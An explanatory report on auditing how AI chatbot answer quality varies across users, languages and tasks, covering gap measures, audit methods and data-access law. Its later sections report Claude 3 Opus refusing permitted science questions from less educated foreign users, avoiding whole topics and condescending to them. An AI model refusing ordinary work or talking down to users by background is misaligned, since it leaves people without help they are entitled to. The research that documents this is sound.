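# Measuring how the quality of AI answers varies between users, languages and tasks

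## What does it mean for an AI system to serve some users worse?

An AI system can give different answers to people who want the same thing. Some of these differences are appropriate, as when a pharmacist asks a customer's age before recommending a dose, but others leave one group of people with worse help than another. Researchers try to tell these cases apart and measure the size of the shortfall. Most recent work is on chatbots and borrows methods from older studies of search engines, speech recognition and hiring.

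Output quality is how well an answer serves the request. A user group is a set of users who share a trait, such as gender, age, dialect, education or country.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, describe such a model as a program that generates text by predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most chatbots pick tokens with some randomness, and a different pick early on changes the text the model uses to predict the rest. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore end in different advice.

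In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tested a user's request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes proposed teaching projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the proportions shifted when the researchers switched the user's name between a woman's and a man's. When they also changed "5" in the request to "some", both names drew the same mix of answers. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence that the name matters. If the name had no effect and each user had an even chance of either reading, the woman would still get teaching projects and the man engineering ones in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter.

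People usually use a language model through a product, in which a developer has combined the model with standing instructions, extra training examples, content filters and perhaps a memory of earlier chats. Any of these additions can make an answer worse or better. Harvey and colleagues therefore distinguish a model audit, which examines what the language model can do, from an application audit, which examines the product people use. Their test case was Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. Earlier researchers had shown that language models respond worse to some dialects of English, but nobody could infer from this how Rufus would behave.

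A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on many models to get comparable scores. An audit checks whether one system meets an expectation, in order to hold its owner to account. Auditors often query the system many times with varied inputs to see whether it performs differently for different people. They may use a benchmark, but a good score is weak evidence unless the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure.

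### What makes one answer worse than another

Eloundou and colleagues scored answers on nine criteria: overall quality, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone and politeness, engagement, and ethical considerations. They counted refusals separately. One could also measure whether users succeed at their task, which depends on what they do with the answer.

Suppose a user writes that one calf has ached since a long flight two days ago, and asks whether it matters. A good answer explains that the cause could be a strained muscle or a blood clot, advises seeing a doctor the same day, and names breathlessness or chest pain as reasons to call an ambulance. A worse answer mentions the clot and the doctor but leaves out the emergency signs. Another might include every fact but open by scolding the user for waiting, which could discourage some people from seeing a doctor at all.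 A chatbot might also decline to discuss symptoms and recommend a professional. None of these answers contains a false statement, so a test that checked only for factual errors would rate them equally.

A study's conclusion can therefore depend on which dimension it measures. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared requests that differed in the user's stated identity and found equal access across groups. GPT-4 nonetheless hedged significantly more for some identities than for others, while the differences in the sentiment of its answers were not statistically significant. The comparison used 30 prompts per group and singled out the strongest differences, which tends to exaggerate their size. It still shows that a count of refusals can miss a difference in how the system talks to people.

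### Who bears the harm

Most older research on algorithmic fairness concerns people whom a system judges, such as applicants whose résumés it ranks or borrowers whose loans it scores. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness. First-person fairness is fairness toward the user taking part in the chat, such as an applicant who asks a chatbot to improve a résumé. One conversation can involve both. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the quality of the help matters to Lakisha and the content of the letter matters to Emily.

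Methods from studies of hiring discrimination transfer to AI systems more easily than the findings do. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. OpenAI's researchers swapped the user's name in much the same way and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the answers. No one could have predicted this from the hiring result, because helping someone is a different task from selecting someone.

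*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature, defines a quality-of-service harm as one that arises when a system disproportionately underperforms for certain groups. Its standard example is speech recognition, where researchers measured word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People the system serves worse lose part of the product's benefit, do extra work to change how they speak, and feel that it wasn't built for them.

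The review classifies demeaning portrayals as representational harms. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that searches for Black-identifying names brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for white-identifying names did. These advertisements demeaned the people with those names, even though the person searching may have found exactly what they wanted. The categories overlap when a chatbot condescends to a user, because this both worsens the service and demeans the user.

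A model can give a poor answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models encoded facts robustly across identities, but the quality of their answers still varied when prompts included identity details irrelevant to the question. Neutralizing those details, while keeping those needed to answer the question, cut the identity-dependent differences by 77% on average.

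### Two gaps

Claims that a system serves one group worse can refer to either of two quantities. Let q(x, A) denote the average quality, over many repetitions, of the answers to request x when it appears to come from group A, and q(x, B) the same average when it appears to come from group B.

**Same-request gap** = the average of q(x, A) − q(x, B) over one fixed set of requests.

The **experienced gap** is the average of q(x, A) over the requests that group A makes, minus the average of q(x, B) over the requests that group B makes.

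Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, no matter who asks. Easy requests make up 80% of group A's requests and 60% of group B's.

- Group A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84
- Group B: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78

The experienced gap is 6 points and the same-request gap is zero. The whole difference comes from the mix of requests, because group A's share of easy requests is 20 percentage points higher and answers to easy requests score 30 points higher than answers to hard ones.

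The mix can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the chatbot does 5 points worse on both kinds of request when they come from group A, so its success rates for that group fall to 85% and 55%. Group A now scores 79% overall, and group B still scores 78%. The experienced gap therefore slightly favors group A, even though group A gets worse answers to both kinds of request.

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) analyzed two weeks of logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, covering 32 million views of a results page by 4 million users. Older users scored higher on all four measures of satisfaction, which included how seldom people had to rephrase a search. But this may partly reflect what they searched for. About 30% of older users, against 13% of younger users, made navigational searches, which look for a particular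 site and are easier for a search engine to handle.

The researchers then kept only navigational searches that every age group had made, that had produced the same page of results and that had ended in a click on the same link. Most of the age difference went away, but only 1.2 million page views remained, under 4% of the total, and these came mainly from popular searches. The researchers say that controlling for more factors makes an audit's conclusions less general.

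Measuring one gap is no substitute for measuring the other. A same-request test leaves out differences in what people ask and how they ask it, and Eloundou and colleagues concede that swapping names misses group differences in topic and writing style. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) documents systematic differences in prompts between user groups, such as heavy and light users. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) reports that one way of expressing a request for advice drew worse answers, even among requests on the same broad topic.

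How users behave later in a conversation can also affect the service they get. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) had language models play different kinds of customer on the same 132 customer-service tasks. One of the chatbots tested, Astra, succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting customers and 72.0% of conversations with customers who asked for reasons. If members of one group ask for reasons more often, they will get worse service, and a test that changes only the user's name will not detect it.

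The experienced gap includes all of this, so measuring it does not reveal its causes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine this problem in models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. They show that when groups differ in their circumstances, even the best possible predictor will not in general score equally well on all of them. Neither equal nor unequal scores, then, reliably show whether a model is fair.

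They also propose reweighting the whole population's results to match one group's mix of cases, then comparing the result with that group's actual score. In the chatbot example, reweighting everyone's results to 60% easy and 40% hard requests gives 78, the same as group B's score, so the mix of requests explains the gap.

A same-request gap of zero does not rule out that the system serves group B worse. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the weighted comparison cannot distinguish cases that are inherently hard from cases that the model handles badly because its developers had too few examples of them. If a system handles one kind of request badly for everyone who makes it, the comparison shows no gap, even when most of those people belong to one group. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a search engine that ranks pages on retirement planning poorly. It gives a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old the same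 bad results, but the 60-year-old needs those pages far more often. A gap of zero also does not show whether a better product could fail on fewer than 40% of group B's hard requests.

### When different answers are right

Both formulas compare the quality of answers rather than their wording, and for some requests equally good answers must differ. The US label for the sleeping drug zolpidem recommends a lower starting dose for women than for men. The notice a landlord must give depends on the country. An assistant that gave everyone the same dose or notice period would misinform some of them.

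Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that research on language models has mostly overlooked cases where fairness requires telling groups apart. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model ignores group membership. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for telling groups apart and half for treating them alike. For example, a model should recognize that the US military draft has applied only to men, or that a shop with a no-headwear rule may refuse an applicant's baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

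Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where the groups differ. Contextual awareness is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of correct distinctions and distinctions drawn where none belonged. A model that draws distinctions everywhere can score well on difference awareness but will score badly on contextual awareness. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, two models from 2024, came close to perfect on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either measure. Telling larger models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness, and could make a model take back a correct statement that women were overrepresented in an occupation.

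Newer models still miss distinctions they should draw and draw ones they shouldn't. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna the benchmark's questions on affirmative action. It recognized 76.8% of the cases that called for a distinction. Follow-up prompts that made it answer again, most of which warned against bias, cut this to 24.8% on average. Having the model first decide whether group membership mattered raised the figure to 89.7%, but its accuracy over all the affirmative-action questions fell from 60.4% to 51.9% because it now drew distinctions on almost every question. A general instruction to differentiate more, or less, cannot replace judging each case.

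That judgement is sometimes about facts and sometimes about values. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a Catholic diocese that prefers Catholics when hiring a director of religious education with a manager who considers ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The law determines the answer in these cases, as a drug label does for a dose. Affirmative action is a question of values, and someone who opposes it would reject the benchmark's answer key. Wang and colleagues accept this. They separate descriptive questions from normative ones and let users of the benchmark choose the parts whose values they share.

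In these tests, the question names the groups. When the relevant group is the user's own, the system also needs good reason to believe the user belongs to it. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name does not reliably reveal anyone's demographic traits, though they see a case for some personalization where it would help the average user. A wrong guess does little harm when the user wants a restaurant recommendation, but an assistant that infers a user's sex from a first name and gives only the zolpidem dose for that sex takes a risk it could avoid by asking or by giving the doses for both sexes.

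An auditor can exclude such requests and use only questions to which the user's group is irrelevant, so that any consistent loss of quality counts as a disparity. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the dose question and mark each answer against the correct dose for the person asking. Identical replies to two users can then receive different marks, and different replies can both be correct.

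## Why do so many claims about answer quality rest on anecdote?

Anyone can test a chatbot for bias in a minute by sending a request under a woman's name, sending it again under a man's name and comparing the answers. The test needs no permission, and the result fits in a screenshot. But most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the answers can differ even when the name has no effect.

### Differences that arise by chance

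Suppose a model gives a good answer to some request 90% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time, whoever asks. In 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs the first answer will be good and the second poor. In another 9% it will be the other way round. The model therefore differs from itself in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. (The 90–10 split is invented, and real rates vary with the model and the question.)

If 1,000 people each try this request once under a woman's name and once under a man's, about 180 of them will see a difference. The woman's name will get the worse answer in about 90 of those cases and the man's name in the rest. The other 820 people will have no difference to post. If the people who post are mostly those who suspected a bias against women, readers could see up to 90 genuine screenshots that all show the woman's name getting the worse answer. People who try more requests are also more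 likely to find a difference, and someone who tries five of this kind has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

Now suppose the model is biased and gives the good answer to men 90% of the time but to women only 80%. The woman then does worse in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs and the man in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. If 1,000 people each try one pair, the woman does worse in 180 cases and the man in 80, and the difference of 100 matches the true gap of 10 percentage points. To find the gap, someone has to count both kinds of case and know how many people tried, because fifty screenshots of women getting worse answers could come from either the biased or the unbiased model.

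Repeating a request many times reduces the effect of chance, but the result still applies only to that request. In the "ECE" example, Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some". One user could send the "5" version a hundred times and correctly report a gender difference, while another could send the "some" version a hundred times and correctly report none. Neither would know how ChatGPT treats women and men in general, because that takes a large and varied sample of requests.

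### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

People also compare a chatbot with their memory of it. By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had become worse. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of the model on several tasks, including identifying whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version labeled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly and the June version 2.4%. Some enthusiasts took this as confirmation of what they had noticed, and journalists wrote headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

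All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero, although neither can tell a prime from any other number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection within weeks in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They ran the models on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. The March version called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost everything composite. They interpreted this to mean that GPT-4's default guess had changed from prime to composite, and that both versions were equally bad at the task.

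They had a similar complaint about the programming test. Chen and colleagues had counted an answer as a success only if the whole of it ran without edits. The June version tended to add explanatory text around its code, so it lost marks even where the code may have been correct.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which seems to rebut the criticism.

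But the revised test may not settle the matter, because most random composites are easy to spot. About two-thirds of those in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version may not have worked like this, but Chen and colleagues describe an error that fits the pattern, in which the model handled multiples of 2 and 5 correctly and then wrongly stated that 3 does not divide 4,323. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30, which leaves only the hard cases. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it would score close to 50% on any evenly balanced set.

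GPT-4's behavior had nonetheless changed a great deal. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its average response fell from 638 characters in the March version to four in the June version, typically just "No". Accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a counting task where always answering "yes" or "no" could not help. The older GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks over the same months.

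Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with the prompt it gets. A user whose usual prompts stop working gets worse help whether or not the model's capability has declined. The study measured changes on particular tasks, including some improvements, but many readers took it as proof of a general decline. James Zou, who co-wrote it, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

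### Complaints that proved right

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirmed the problem and attributed it to three bugs. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The other two bugs affected how the model chose tokens. One could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable token.

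About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A low failure rate can affect many people if they each send many messages. If every message independently had a 0.8% chance of failing, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one failure.

The failures clustered by user, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person could get a run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Misrouting also peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% of those made through Google's, so a Google Cloud customer who dismissed the complaints could have been describing their own experience accurately.

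Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and partly because the scores were too noisy to show a small decline. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On April 23, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model.

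| Change | In effect, 2026 | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default, as most did |
| A bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Users who came back to a session after more than an hour |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Users of three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

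Whether the bug affected someone depended on how they worked. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 sessions waiting in the background when the report came out, and he estimated in a blog post that he spent more time in such old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). Someone who finished every task in one sitting would never have encountered the bug.

Anthropic did not publish the share of users affected this time. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug harder to find, and too few employees used the same version as the public. The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only when engineers ran a broader set during the investigation.

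InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 actions, such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code before changing it to changing it straight away. This is much better evidence than a remembered impression because it compares Claude's earlier and later behavior, but it cannot show how many other users had the same trouble.

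An anecdote can prove that something happens. One screenshot of Thai characters in the middle of an English answer is enough to show a fault, because a working system should almost never produce them. An anecdote can also suggest a test, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases changes. The complaint that Claude seemed less intelligent was harder to use, because a working model also gives some poor answers.

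Complaints can't show how often answers are bad, because nobody counts the requests that went well. They also can't show that one group gets worse service than another, because some people complain more readily than others. Users can also be right about a decline and wrong about its cause. Many users suspected Anthropic of rationing its computing power, which the company denies. It does say it made one deliberate tradeoff, lowering the default effort to make answers faster.

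### Why better evidence is scarce

The most direct way to measure the gap in quality that users experience would be to score the answers each group receives. But AI companies hold those conversations, and even their own researchers work under restrictions. Eloundou and colleagues had 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users. They used only data they were permitted to analyze, removed personal details first, and showed human raters only chats from public datasets. They concede that outsiders can repeat their method but cannot directly reproduce their results.

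The logs also seldom record who the users are. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and a name doesn't establish someone's ethnicity, age or education. This problem predates ChatGPT. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked in or near algorithmic fairness and found that practitioners often lacked the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias.

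Outsiders can run their own tests, but the system may change before anyone can check the result. OpenAI offers dated versions of its models for this reason, though Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that these stayed available for only a few months. A company can also change a product's settings or standing instructions without renaming the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

Many outside researchers, including Chen and colleagues in their tests of GPT-4, send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query the model directly. An API makes it easy to send thousands of prompts, but it bypasses much of the product that most people use. In April 2026, even a perfect test of Claude through its API would have found nothing wrong, because all three changes were in Claude Code and two related products.

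### Guessing demographics from names

A researcher who has users' names but no demographic records can infer each user's likely gender or ethnicity from the name. The researcher can then look for gaps in answer quality between groups without asking millions of people to disclose anything. But some of the guesses will be wrong, and the errors distort the measured gap.

Suppose answers average 70 points for women and 80 for men, and 80% of the people in each inferred group are labeled correctly. The people labeled as women then average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72, and the people labeled as men average 78, so the measured gap is 6 points when the true gap is 10. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of correct labels in the two inferred groups.

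This formula assumes that mislabeled people get the same quality of answer as the rest of their real group, which isn't true if the chatbot itself reacts to names. Suppose it gives answers worth 70 points to anyone whose name suggests a woman and 80 to anyone whose name suggests a man. With equal numbers of women and men and the same 80% accuracy, women average 72 and men 78, so the real gap is 6 points but the measured gap is 10. The same method now overstates the gap, and researchers may not be able to tell from the logs alone which case applies.

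Names also don't reveal many traits that could matter, such as education or disability. Users have not agreed to have their traits guessed, and Andrus and colleagues' interviews raised the question of whether a private company should infer people's demographics at all.

A paired-prompt audit sends the same request many times, changing only the cue to who is asking. The auditor invents the user, so nobody has to guess who the user is. The result then describes how the model reacts to names. Eloundou and colleagues point out that language models associate names with gender, race, religion and age to varying extents, so finding no effect with one set of names does not rule out a reaction to a clearer cue.

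### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European Union law treats some personal data as especially sensitive, including data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). The EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers of "high-risk" AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Providers of other systems, which would include many ordinary chatbots, did not have that permission.

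They now can, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a to the AI Act when it took effect in late July 2026. The article extends the permission to the providers of all AI systems and models, and to the organizations that deploy them. The bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Processing must be strictly necessary, meaning that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. The company must secure the data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

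For an outside evaluator, the most important condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A company that learns its users' ethnicity for a bias test cannot use Article 4a to share those records with a university. The article also does not require the makers of ordinary chatbots to run such tests, and a company that never asked its users about their ethnicity still doesn't know it. General data protection law applies to data on gender, age, education and country, but these are not on the sensitive list, so a lack of special permission cannot explain why studies of those groups are rare.

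The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 to keep the rule that sensitive data could be processed for bias testing only when strictly necessary, and the final text keeps it. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposed extension made sensitive data easier to process when it should have placed stronger duties on developers. This criticism is partly right for ordinary chatbots, because the adopted text permits bias testing but doesn't require it.

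The legislature is still considering a separate "data omnibus". Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that member states agreed their position on it in October 2026. Their version would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

### Access for outside researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a classification (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet use this right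 to obtain ChatGPT data.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two ways researchers will be able to get data. Under Article 40(4), officially vetted researchers can request data for work on "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, public health and minors. A study of whether ChatGPT gives some ethnic groups worse medical answers could plausibly qualify, but a general interest in answer quality might not. Article 40(12) also covers unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, but only for data that are publicly accessible on the service. This would help little here, because most people's conversations with a chatbot are private.

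It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they expect this to be settled only as the Commission supervises the company. If the law covers only search, researchers may get data on how ChatGPT picks and cites web pages but none on how it helps someone draft a letter or understand a diagnosis.

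The vetted route is still new. By May 2026, 49 researchers had used it across all platforms, with AI risks among the most common subjects, according to MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026). Even a researcher who successfully requested ChatGPT conversations would have to work out which users belonged to which group.

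## Does the same question get a worse answer when a different person asks?

A paired-prompt audit compares the answers to the same request when only the cue to who is asking changes. The cue may be a name, a short biography, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Results range from no detectable gap to a 25-percentage-point loss in accuracy.

### An experiment borrowed from hiring

The method comes from research on job discrimination. If employers call back fewer Black applicants, they may be reacting to race or to differences in schooling and experience, and hiring records can't fully separate the two. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote the résumés themselves for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* and assigned the names at random. A Black-sounding name was as likely to appear on a strong résumé as on a weak one, so only the name could explain a consistent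 difference in callbacks.

Researchers sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. The 50% callback advantage of white-sounding names was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes, but a better résumé raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones. An audit that used only weak résumés would therefore have measured a different gap. Similarly, a chatbot audit that uses only one kind of request can measure a gap that doesn't hold for other kinds.

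A chatbot is easier to test than an employer. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so experimenters send different résumés and assign the names at random to even out the differences. A language model without stored memory handles each request afresh, so an auditor can send it the same words under both names as often as the budget allows.

### How a paired-prompt audit works

The auditor starts with requests whose right answer is the same for everyone, such as science exam questions. A question about zolpidem dosage would not work, because the right dose depends on who is taking it. Sometimes an expert has to judge whether a question qualifies. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, had a doctor confirm that the user's demographics made no difference to whether each symptom in their medical questions called for medical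 attention.

The auditor then chooses the cues, preferably several for each group, since any single name may also suggest an age or a social class. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, its settings and its instructions. This is hard when the cue is a way of writing. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had used to test models for dialect bias. Crowdworkers had rewritten each tweet in standard English and had been told to keep nearly all the swear words. In over 10% of pairs, the original still contained more swearing than the rewrite. Rude prompts tend to draw ruder answers, so a model could give worse answers to the originals without reacting to the dialect.

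Sending the same prompt with the same cue several times measures the noise floor, which is how much the answers vary on their own. Whoever scores the answers should not see which cue produced them. When Eloundou and colleagues showed their scoring model which answer had gone to which group, it rated nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the labels.

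Finally, the auditor subtracts one cue's average score from the other's within each request, and averages these differences to estimate the same-request gap.

Suppose answers to an easy question score 95 with one cue and 93 with the other, and answers to a hard question score 60 and 58. Scores differ by 35 points between the questions but only 2 between the cues. If each cue had its own set of questions, a slightly harder set could hide the 2-point difference or create a false one. Subtracting one cue's score from the other's on the same question avoids this problem.

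If such a test shows a consistent gap, the cue caused it for that model and that set of requests. The test does not measure how many real users send the cue.

### Exam questions with a biography attached

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested whether a user's education, English proficiency and country of origin affect the quality of a model's answers. The researchers put a short first-person biography before a multiple-choice question and told the model to reply with one of the answer choices. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The models were 2024 versions of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. The researchers ran every experiment four times and included a baseline with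 no biography.

GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. The researchers asked it to describe someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and for some biographies they specified that the person spoke poor English. The exam questions stayed in standard English, so badly written questions could not have caused worse answers.

On TruthfulQA, all three models lost accuracy when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker. Accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both. On SciQ, the losses were clearest for Claude. Llama's were borderline, and GPT-4's losses for less educated users were not statistically significant.

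A stricter comparison used matched biographies, which kept the hobbies and other details the same and changed only the education. The researchers wrote one such pair for an American and one for an Iranian. These are the percentages of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
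|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 2.4 points when the American user had less education, and by 25.5 points when the Iranian user did. On TruthfulQA, the drops were smaller, at about 2 and 11 points. Neither low education nor Iranian origin lowered the score much on its own, so a study that varied one trait at a time would have missed most of the effect. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on either set of questions.

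Llama's results are harder to interpret. Every biography cut its SciQ score by more than 11 points, and the score was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text in front of the question may have lowered the scores, regardless of who the user was. On TruthfulQA, Llama scored higher with all four biographies than with none, and highest with the less educated Iranian. Comparing results with the no-biography baseline therefore mixes the effect of who the user is with the effect of including any biography at all. Comparing one biography with another avoids this.

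### Refusals and condescension

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a refusal whenever a model endorsed none of the answer choices. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. It refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from educated foreigners, so here too only the combination of less education and foreign origin mattered. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every type of user.

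Refusals earn no credit in the accuracy scores, so part of Claude's loss comes from refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude often answered the same question correctly when the biography was different or absent. In some refusals, it told the user that, given their background, it did not want to guess and mislead them. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also avoided topics including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks.

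The researchers read the refusals and marked those with condescending, patronizing or mocking language. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of its refusals to educated users. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words".

The researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. It could also learn to withhold an answer to avoid misinforming someone. The study did not test either explanation.

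### How realistic were the biographies?

In the 2024 version of the paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledged that language models caricature the people they imitate, and that the generated biographies "may exaggerate results". A request for a "very uneducated" person who speaks poor English seems likely to produce a caricature. Few people describe their life in a paragraph before asking a science question, although the researchers point out that ChatGPT's memory feature stores similar facts and carries them into later chats.

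The researchers also tested real biographies, adapted from PhD students' pages on university websites by changing the names, countries and institutions. With these realistic biographies, Claude answered 95.2% of SciQ questions correctly for an American man and 92.9% for an Iranian man. This 2.3-point difference is far smaller than the losses the study is known for.

The 2026 version reports no systematic difference between the results for real and generated biographies, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's scores. Llama answered 67.4% of SciQ questions correctly with the generated biography of an educated American and about 90% with the real ones. Claude's score for a less educated Iranian also varied with the biography, from 69.3% with one to about 80% with two others. The study shows that Claude 3 Opus could withhold correct answers because of an irrelevant description of the user. It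 can't establish how Claude would have treated a real less educated person, because the researchers could not find suitable real biographies.

### Real requests with the name changed

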